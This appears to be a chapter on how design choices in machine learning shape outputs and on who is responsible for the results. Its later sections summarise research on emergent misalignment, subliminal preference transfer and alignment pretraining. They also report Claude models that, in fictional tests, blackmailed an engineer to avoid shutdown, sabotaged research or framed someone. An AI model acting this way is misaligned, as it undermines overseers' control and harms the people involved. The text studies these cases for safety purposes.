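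A clustering method can have any two of the properties. Suppose a method keeps joining the nearest neighbours. If it stops when two groups are left, it can never return three groups, so it lacks richness. If it joins everyone within a fixed distance of each other, it lacks scale-invariance. If it joins everyone within half of the largest distance, it lacks consistency, which can be shown with an example similar to one in *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*. Three people stand at distance 1 from each other, so nobody is within half of the largest distance of anyone else, and all three stay separate. Then two of them move apart to distance 2. Half of the largest distance is now 1, and the third person is within that distance of both others, so all three form a single group, although nobody has moved closer to anyone. A developer who chooses one of these stopping rules is therefore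 also choosing which property to give up.

Critics reply that some of the properties are not worth having. Richness requires that the method be able to put each person in a separate group, which is useless to the bank, and the proof depends on that case. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) argues that richness also causes problems for learning in general, and points out that consistency excludes k-means. Cohen-Addad and colleagues call consistency "somewhat questionable". They imagine a group that tightens into two clumps, which can happen without any distance inside the group growing. It would then be natural to count two groups, but consistency forbids it.

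Cohen-Addad and colleagues weaken consistency by requiring the same groups only if the elbow method still picks the same number of groups. They prove that single linkage, which joins nearest neighbours first, has this weaker property as well as the other two. K-means also has all three when the groups are well separated and similar in size. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) weakens consistency in a different way and also finds the three properties compatible.

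These criticisms are convincing, and they limit what Kleinberg's theorem can show about human judgment. The theorem rules out any clustering method that meets three seemingly harmless requirements, but it doesn't prove that groups are arbitrary or that clustering is hopeless. The repair by Cohen-Addad and colleagues also needs a measure of error and a rule for counting groups, and the bank would have to choose both.

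### Two descriptions that fit the same data

Other unsupervised methods look for the hidden quantities behind the data. For pictures of a car, these might be its colour and the angle of the camera. Researchers call a description disentangled if each of its variables varies with only one of these quantities. Such a description would suit the bank because an employee could read it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabelled data alone isn't enough to identify a disentangled description.

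Suppose that an applicant's records depend on two hidden quantities, earning power (e) and caution (c). They are independent of each other, and each follows the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define two new quantities that mix them:

```
u = (c + e) / √2
v = (c - e) / √2
```

Someone with an earning power of 1 and a caution of 0 has u = 0.71 and v = −0.71. If their earning power rises to 2, u becomes 1.41 and v becomes −1.41. So a change in one real factor changes both new quantities, and neither means anything the bank would recognise.

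Yet u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. On a graph of e against c, the applicants form a round cloud, and going from e and c to u and v only turns the cloud by 45 degrees, which leaves it looking the same. Since e and c can be worked out from u and v, every rule that produces records from earning power and caution has a counterpart that produces exactly the same records from u and v. Both rules give every possible record the same probability, so collecting more records won't help the bank tell them apart.

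Other angles work too, except quarter turns, so there are infinitely many such twins. If the factors don't follow bell curves, one can stretch each factor until it does, turn the cloud, and then undo the stretching. Under the theorem, any set of two or more independent factors that vary continuously can be mixed reversibly in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but keep the probabilities the same.

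Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that the task can be done in practice, because the real world may have structure that a method can exploit if its built-in assumptions fit. They argue that somebody has to supply those assumptions and ought to state them. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures whose true factors they knew. They ran each method at six settings, with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

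Part of the result is an accident of the random start, as the decision on a borderline loan applicant can be. But a bank that trains fifty models has to keep one, and the employee who picks it needs some idea of what a good description looks like. If labels are the only dependable way to check a description, human judgment about the right answer returns when the bank selects a model.

### What image networks pick up without labels

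Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested two networks that had learned from 1.2 million pictures without any labels. iGPT had learned to predict the next pixel of a picture, much as a language model predicts the next word, and SimCLRv2 had learned to match altered copies of the same picture. Both used ImageNet, a collection of pictures from the web. The networks never received the names of the objects in the pictures, but people had chosen the pictures for the collection and sorted them by those objects.

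An image network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and similar lists mean the network treats the pictures as alike. Steed and Caliskan used these lists to adapt a test from psychology. For example, they measured whether pictures of men were closer to pictures of offices, and pictures of women closer to pictures of family life, than the other way round. They then shuffled the pictures of men and women between the two groups many times and counted how often chance alone produced a gap as large.

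Of the 15 associations that psychologists had found in people, 8 appeared in at least one of the two networks. Both networks linked men with careers and women with family, and white people with tools and black people with weapons. The other seven tests gave no significant result, but they used few pictures. The basic test of race, for instance, had only six photographs of each group. When the researchers used 40 photographs of each group, iGPT linked white people with pleasant pictures and black people with unpleasant ones.

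Steed and Caliskan also gave iGPT the heads of ten artificial people and had it complete each picture eight times. Of the completed pictures of women, 52.5% showed them in a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the pictures of men, 7.5% showed them shirtless or in a low-cut top, and 42.5% showed them in a suit or other work clothes. Steed and Caliskan think the networks learned these patterns from how pictures on the web portray people. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the networks on different pictures.

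Sirotkin and colleagues asked whether the prediction task makes a difference too. A person has to devise the question that a self-supervised network learns to answer. One such question is how far a picture has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). A contrastive task trains the network to give similar numbers to two altered copies of one picture and, in most versions, different numbers to different pictures. In a clustering task, the computer sorts the pictures into groups and the network learns to predict each picture's group.

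One study compared 11 self-supervised networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet, and ran 39 association tests on each. It counted an association if fewer than 1% of random shuffles produced one as strong. The network that predicted rotation showed none. ODC, a clustering network, showed two, and the contrastive networks showed between 8 and 12. Chance alone would produce about 0.4 per network across the 39 tests.

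The comparison has a weakness, because the networks came from other researchers, who had trained them in different ways. Training took between 70 and 440 passes through the collection, in batches of 256 to 4,096 pictures. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the pattern, though, since ODC had trained the longest and showed only two associations. The most useful comparison may be between the rotation network, which had no associations, and an exception mentioned in the study, a network that had learned to predict the relative position of two patches of a picture. That network was among those with the most associations, although it isn't contrastive. The two had the same batch size, number of passes and initial learning rate. So the task probably did matter, but whether it was contrastive doesn't fully explain the difference.

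Sirotkin and colleagues also ran the tests on networks with random weights and found many associations there too, even though an untrained network can't have learned a stereotype. For 13 of these associations, they scrambled the pixels of some of the test pictures so that no people or objects were recognisable, and 11 of the associations remained. Pleasant pictures and pictures of light skin both tend to be brighter, so some of the tests partly measure brightness. The number of associations found in a trained network is therefore hard to interpret on its own. Differences between trained networks are more informative, because all of them were tested on the same pictures.

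Developers can act on such differences. Sirotkin and colleagues found that reading a network's numbers from one stage earlier could change the total strength of its associations by 9% while changing its accuracy by only 0.01%. Nobody supplied labels in these cases, but developers chose the pictures, the task and the stage from which to read the numbers.

### How PULSE turned Barack Obama white

PULSE, the program that turned a blurred photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man, shows how two such choices can combine. According to VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*, the picture came from Face Depixelizer, an online tool that ran PULSE, and soon set off an argument about racial bias.

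A blurred photo doesn't contain enough information to recover the original, because many different faces shrink to the same blurred picture. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarges pictures by up to 64 times in each direction, so each blurred pixel becomes as many as 4,096 sharp ones. It searches for a matching face among those that the network StyleGAN can draw, starting from a random face and adjusting it in small steps until the face, once shrunk, matches the blurred photo.

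PULSE uses a StyleGAN that other researchers had already trained on faces from the photo site Flickr. LaCroix and Prince trace the failure to training on photographs of mostly white celebrities, which is slightly inaccurate. The developers used a celebrity collection to test PULSE and to train the older methods they compared it with.

After the criticism, the team added a section on bias to their paper and tested several explanations. Widening or narrowing the search made no difference, and neither did starting it from many random points. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of the photos of black people, 83.4% of those of white people, and a higher share for every other group, so failed searches didn't seem to be the main cause. The team attributed most of the bias to StyleGAN. An earlier analysis had found that 72.6% of the faces it generates are white and 10.1% are black. Menon and colleagues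 pointed out that any program built on StyleGAN inherits this imbalance.

According to Kurenkov's account of the dispute in The Gradient (2020), LeCun wrote that such systems are biased when their data is biased. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected that data is not the only source of bias. LeCun replied that he had never claimed it was, and that he meant this particular case.

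In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) gave PULSE blurred pictures of cats and dogs, using a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs, but only 2% of the dogs into cats. When cats made up 80% of the training pictures, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats and 1% of the cats into dogs.

The reversal supports LeCun, since the mix of training pictures determined which animal disappeared. But a fifth of the training pictures showed cats, and far fewer than a fifth of the results did. A short calculation explains how that can happen. Suppose a blurred picture looks rather like a cat, so that a cat is twice as likely to produce it as a dog is. Dogs are four times as common, so the picture probably still shows a dog:

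```
chance of a dog = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.67
```

If no blurred picture is more than 20% likely to show a cat rather than a dog, a program that always gives the most likely answer will draw a dog every time.

Jalal and colleagues propose a different rule, posterior sampling, in which the program draws at random from the possible originals in proportion to how likely each one is. For the blurred picture above, it would draw a cat a third of the time. In their experiments, this rule made about as many mistakes on cats as on dogs without any change to the training pictures, so Gebru was also right, even about this case.

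The new rule can produce more mistakes. Suppose a blur hides everything about the animal in 100 pictures, 80 of dogs and 20 of cats. A program that always draws a dog makes 20 mistakes, all on cats. A program that samples turns 16 cats into dogs and 16 dogs into cats, for 32 mistakes. It draws the right proportion of cats overall, but it still gets an individual cat wrong four times as often as an individual dog.

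A developer could instead require the same error rate for every group. Jalal and colleagues prove that this requirement conflicts with keeping the overall proportions right whenever one group is a majority and the blur can confuse it with the others. Someone also has to decide which groups count, because a program with equal error rates for white and Asian people can't also have equal rates for white, South Asian and East Asian people, unless the blur never confuses the last two. Developers have to judge for themselves which kind of fairness to prefer, because neither the photographs nor the mathematics determines the answer.

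### Choosing what a language model reads

Developers train a language model on only some of the text that exists. They collect web pages and then run filters to remove what they consider useless or harmful, and a filter can unfairly remove more text by some writers than by others.

In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, speakers of one dialect wrote 100,000. A filter for offensive language mistakes some of their everyday words for insults, so it wrongly removes 30% of their documents, compared with 5% of everyone else's. Their share of the text then falls from 10% to about 7.6%. The model will train on less of their language and will probably be slightly worse at predicting it, although the developer never decided anything about dialects.

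O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, list cultural bias among the known problems with filtering, along with mistakes and the difficulty of handling many languages. They add that some leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how, or how much. Outsiders therefore can't check whose writing these developers left out.

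Their own experiment shows how much a filter can change. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using the same architecture and the same amount of text (550 billion tokens), but varied the filter. They wanted to keep some of the models from learning anything about topics in biology that might help someone make a weapon. To build the filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. They then removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

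The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics, and no better than chance on one version of the test. Their general knowledge declined very little. They were also resistant to further training on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They could still use such information if it appeared in the prompt. The choice of text therefore had a large and lasting effect on what the models could say, even though all of them were trained to predict the next word.

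The experiment also gives some idea of how much harmless text a crude filter discards. In the final stage of training, the list of terms flagged 9.36% of documents. For one model, O'Brien and colleagues added a second check by a small network, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which left only 4.96% of documents flagged. By that standard, nearly half of the documents flagged by the list were acceptable. The researchers had deliberately accepted too much filtering in order to miss less of the dangerous text. Developers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms in supervised learning, but here the false alarms remove people's writing from the training data. The second check also introduced human labels into a form of training that is supposed to work without them.

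Training text affects how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the material about AI in their training text. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents depicted AI systems behaving badly, and the other's depicted them behaving well.

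The researchers then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users wanted. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had written artificial documents to match the questions they took from articles, but not the ones they took from textbooks.

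| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The stories of bad AI made little difference. Guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so a rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model had no clear preference. The researchers measured uncertainty by varying the wording and order of the questions, not by training each model several times, so some of the smaller gaps might come from the models' random starting points. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting with real power.

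The later stage of a chatbot's training might erase these differences, so Tice and colleagues trained all four models the same way in that stage. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about good AI.

The model trained on text about bad AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Before the experiment, a developer could reasonably have expected the opposite. A developer may therefore know that the choice of text will influence a model and still be wrong about the direction of the effect.

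## How far the results of design choices can be foreseen or traced

A choice can matter, like the choice to train a model on stories about bad AI, without anyone knowing beforehand what it will do.

An output depends on a choice if a different choice would have led to a different output. A choice fixes an output if making the same choice again would always lead to the same output. The person who chose could foresee the output if they had good reason to expect it beforehand. For example, when a gardener scatters a packet of mixed seeds, the plants that grow depend on the choice of packet, since another packet would have grown other plants. But that choice doesn't fix which plant comes up where, and the gardener can foresee that poppies will grow but not that a particular one will grow by the gate.

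The experiments on labels, training text and objectives show that a system's outputs depend on these choices. In the health study, for example, the make-up of the top group depended on the label. That result doesn't establish whether the label alone determined which patients were in the group, or whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the problem.

### Equally accurate networks that disagree

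Early in an epidemic, two very different diseases can produce the same figures. Let β be the number of people each patient infects per day at the start, and D the number of days a patient stays infectious. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of patients grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D. The standard model of epidemics also gives the largest share of the population that will be ill at the same time:

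```
R    = β × D
peak = 1 - (1 + ln R) / R
```

| | β | D | Early growth rate | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Disease 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

A program given data from only the first weeks can't tell these diseases apart. Which one it reports depends on the value of D where its search happens to start. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this model to introduce underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on test data resembling the training data.

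To look for the problem in deep learning, they trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random steps in training. The networks correctly named about 75.9% of ordinary test pictures on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

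On average, two of the networks gave different answers to 16% of the ordinary test pictures. This rose to 51% for photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, although overall accuracy on those photographs hardly varied between networks. So a developer could have predicted the total number of mistakes quite well without knowing which pictures the network would get wrong.

Chance can affect stereotypes too. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times and adapted each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each model treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's answers and the real share of women in each profession was weak in some of the 100 models (0.3) and strong in others (0.7), although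 all of them did about equally well at the main task.

The evidence from medicine is thinner. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, but there were only 287 such photographs.

These results count against the claim that a developer's choices fix every output. But they give the bank little excuse, because it can train ten networks with different seeds and see which applicants get different decisions. A person could then decide those cases. The bank can't blame chance for refusing Ana if it never checked how much chance affected the decision. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any behaviour that matters in use, since passing ordinary accuracy tests doesn't guarantee it.

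### What insecure code taught a chatbot

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a much stranger result by accident while fine-tuning language models, which means training finished models a little further on a small set of examples. Their examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

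The models fine-tuned on insecure code wrote insecure code, as expected. But they also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparisons from the original study. Models trained on secure code did not develop the broad misbehaviour. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not show it on the standard test questions if the users in the training data had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. A developer who inspected only the answers in the two insecure-code datasets therefore could not have told the harmful one from the harmless one.

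Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model, fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues in which up to 40% of a small model's answers were misaligned. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced the effect with harmless examples that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

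The effect has limits. In the OpenAI experiments, insecure code had to make up 75% of the training data to cause even mild misalignment, although 25% was enough when the data contained bad health advice instead. Fine-tuning an affected model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, even though the content stayed the same.

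Some of the cures may be less thorough than they look. Dubiński and colleagues tried three, including mixing good examples into the training material and training on them afterwards. Each could bring misbehaviour on the standard questions close to zero, but some misbehaviour remained when a question resembled the training material. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first cured a model with only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the quick cure disappeared.

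Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking one small set of internal directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size made almost no difference. That suggests a single internal cause. But when Li and colleagues found the direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question open and reports that the measured rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

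### Predicting the damage before training

Li and colleagues argue that the effect of harmful fine-tuning is predictable. Before fine-tuning six language models, they recorded the models' internal activity on the training examples and on 822 ordinary user requests. For each request, they measured how far the activity was from the average for the training examples. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model rate how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100.

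*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests closer to the training examples drew more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between a request's distance from those examples and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering and 0 no relation. The paper also reports that the models' internal activity, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards.

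This is progress, though it mostly helps someone who already suspects the training data. The distances indicate which requests are likely to go worst if the training does damage, but not whether a new set of examples will do any. Li and colleagues knew to look for evil answers because others had already found them.

The method also fails on small changes of wording. When Li and colleagues added a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a question, the ratings for that question spanned an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance hardly predicted these swings. A more elaborate measure did better, but they had to fit it to the answers of the already damaged model, so a developer couldn't use it before training.

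### Lists of numbers and a favourite animal

A developer who reads every training example may still miss a preference that the model will learn from them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. They instructed a model to love wolves and had it continue lists of numbers, discarding any answer that contained anything besides three-digit numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these lists and asked it in various ways for its favourite animal. The copy mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

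Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the weights that teacher and student have in common. Suppose a single weight affects both which numbers a model writes and how often it names wolves. The teacher's weight is 1 and the student's is 0. Training the student to write the teacher's numbers pushes the student's weight towards 1, so it also names wolves more often. If the network used separate weights for numbers and animals, copying the numbers would not change how often the student names wolves.

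Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute by training a small add-on. It fell to 12.9% when they tested the student without the standard opening instruction used in fine-tuning. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and a student from another model family, Llama 3.1, showed no effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers also destroys the signal and argues that the student must start from the same weights as the teacher.

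*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts both papers. In its experiments, a preference could pass between models with different starting weights, training text or architectures, and LoRA wasn't necessary. As of late 2026, specialists therefore disagreed about when developers should worry about such transfer.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast such effects. They built four collections of examples that would shift a model's preferences, and had people and language models remove anything visibly related to those preferences. A keyword search and a language model's reading of the remaining data both predicted no effect. The researchers' own method averages the internal activity that the examples cause in an untrained copy of the model, then adds this average to the copy's activity while it answers questions. The table shows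 how often one model named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was good for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and wrong about the direction for New York. The researchers also reported the best result from a range of settings, and it isn't clear how a developer who didn't yet know the outcome would choose among them. Still, even an unreliable forecast may be useful as a warning, because it took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning the model and checking the result.

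In all of these experiments, somebody knew where the data came from. Nobody could find any sign of a wolf in the numbers, but the researchers knew which model had generated them and what they had told it. A developer who records where training data came from can use this kind of knowledge without being able to detect anything in the data itself.

### Distant effects on purpose

Anthropic has deliberately used training material to change how its models behave in situations very different from those in the material. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, its Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on several kinds of material.

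| Further training | Amount | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the advice material worked as well as 28 times as much material resembling the tests, and the model also did better on a broader audit. This is the most striking result because the AI in the advice material only discusses a human's dilemma, while in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and can act on it by sending emails or using other tools.

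Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those used to test it, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this weakness.

In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues also found that stories of good AI reduce misaligned choices. A developer who uses such stories today has good reason to expect them to help.

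The experiments don't show that Anthropic could have predicted all this from the start. Kutasov and colleagues call several results surprising and say trying many versions of the training material was among the most important parts of the work. Leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the principles better raised the rate of misaligned actions from about 1% to 19%. They don't fully understand why some methods work. They tested mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out misbehaviour in situations nobody thought to include.

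Still, a company that can improve behaviour in distant situations by choosing the right text can't plausibly claim that such effects are beyond its control. It gains this control by trying something, measuring the result and trying again, so the control extends only to behaviour that the company has thought to measure.

### Tracing a refusal to a past borrower

Even if nobody foresaw an output, someone may be able to trace its source afterwards. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were left out or given more or less weight.

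The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Suppose the bank uses a crude model with a single weight, θ, which is also the score it gives every applicant. The bank trains it on ten past borrowers, four of whom failed to repay and are labeled 1. The average squared error is smallest when θ is 4/10, or 0.4. If the bank removes the record of Ben, who failed to repay, the best value becomes 3/9, or 0.333. Ben's record therefore raised Ana's score by 0.067.

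Training a large model again for every example would cost far too much. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines the best-known shortcut, the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017. It estimates the effect of removing an example without any retraining:

```
change in s ≈ (1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)
```

- s is the output in question, here Ana's score.
- n is the number of training examples.
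- z is the example to remove, here Ben's record, and L(z) is the model's error on it.
- ∇L(z) lists how quickly that error rises as each weight rises.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly the slopes of the average error change as each weight changes. It measures how firmly the training examples as a whole hold the weights in place.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. Multiplying by it turns Ben's pull on the weights into an estimate of how far they would move without him.
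- ∇s lists how quickly Ana's score rises as each weight rises.

In the crude model, Ben's error is (θ − 1)², which changes at a rate of 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2. The Hessian is 2, and since the score is θ, ∇s is 1. The formula gives 1/10 × 1 × 1/2 × (−1.2) = −0.06. The true change was −0.067, so the estimate is close even with only ten borrowers.

The formula is much harder to apply to deep networks. It assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface, but according to *Under the Influence*, developers rarely train networks that far, and the surface often has flat or downward-curving stretches where the formula fails. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights would also have 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

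Checking the estimates takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. The researchers picked 50 training examples at random. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of those examples, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. They needed many seeds because chance differences between runs can easily hide the effect of a single example.

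The estimates are often poor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable and inaccurate in larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

A plausible source may also turn out not to be the cause. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the internal features behind emergent misalignment and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

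For questions of responsibility, however, the bank doesn't usually need to trace Ana's refusal to one borrower. Suppose staff recorded late payments too strictly for 500 people in North. Removing any one of these records would change almost nothing, because the other 499 would have the same effect on the network. Correcting all 500 and retraining the network might change a great deal. This tests the effect of a decision that somebody made, and it takes one extra training run, or a few with different seeds to allow for chance. The health study similarly compared three labels. A developer may therefore be able to trace an output to a choice even when they can't trace it to a particular training example.

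### When a surprise stops being an excuse

Betley and colleagues had a good excuse for not expecting that fine-tuning on insecure code would lead their models to praise Nazis, because nobody had reported such an effect. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on insecure code today doesn't have that excuse, because the effect is now well documented and the knowledge condition covers what a person should have known as well as what they did know.

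That developer still can't predict any particular answer, however much they read, because a few random characters at the end of a question can turn a harmless reply into a vicious one. But the developer can expect hostile or dangerous replies to questions that have nothing to do with programming. They would probably find some by asking the finished model a few dozen such questions. This supplies part of what was missing from May's comparison with the drunk, since the developer now knows what sort of harm to look for and has an easy way to look for it.

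It is fair to expect a company whose business is training language models to follow published research on how such training goes wrong, but less fair to expect this of a small firm that pays for a fine-tuning service and uploads its old customer emails. The company that runs the service is better placed to know the research, and could warn its customers or test their models for them.

It is also hard to know how broad a warning to take from a published result. The first experiments gave developers a reason to be careful about training on insecure code, and later ones extended it to bad advice. After Tan and colleagues' work on unusual tastes, the lesson might be that almost any narrow training can have strange effects. That is too vague to help a developer choose between two datasets, but it does justify testing a model on unrelated questions after any fine-tuning, because the test takes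 little effort whatever the data was.

Passing the standard test questions used to be a fairly good defence for a developer. That defence has been weaker since Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can pass those questions and still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. A careful developer would now also test some questions that resemble the training data, although nobody can test every possible resemblance.

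Subliminal learning is a harder case because specialists disagree about when it occurs. It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for believing the wrong paper about starting weights. But a developer who knows that a badly behaved model wrote the training data can look for another source of data without settling that dispute.

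## What responsibility follows from a design choice, and for whom

A developer who could have found a problem by asking a few dozen test questions, but didn't, is easier to blame than the makers of the cancer program, who had a good reason to accept false alarms. Yet according to the last premise of the argument from design choices, both are responsible. Philosophers who write about AI have defended several accounts of what that responsibility could be.

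### Blame for carelessness

On the most familiar account, people are to blame for harm they would have prevented by taking reasonable care. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into three tests for an experiment on juries: whether a careful person would have acted differently, whether that would have prevented the harm, and whether harm of that sort was foreseeable. The tests come from American law, but they suit moral blame too. Suppose the bank kept the postcode in its data and never counted the refusals in each area. A careful lender would have counted them, some people in North would have got loans without the postcode, and the history of redlining made the harm foreseeable, so the bank is to blame. The makers of the cancer program are not to blame if a careful programmer would have made the same trade.

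*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a disputed way to make carelessness precise, which is to compare the expected harm with the benefit:

```
careless if  P × L > B
```

P is the probability of the harm, L is its size and B is the benefit of going ahead. Suppose the lending network earns the bank 5 million euros a year and has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing people in North, costing them 2 million euros in total. The expected harm is 100,000 euros, so the network seems well worth the risk. Developers might similarly argue that even large risks from AI are small compared with its benefits.

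But the bank could also have kept the network and counted the refusals. If counting them would have cost 3,000 and led the bank to fix the problem, the bank saved only 3,000 by not counting. That saving is the benefit to compare with 100,000, and on this comparison the bank was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that developers can't easily claim to predict their systems' benefits accurately while calling the harms impossible to predict.

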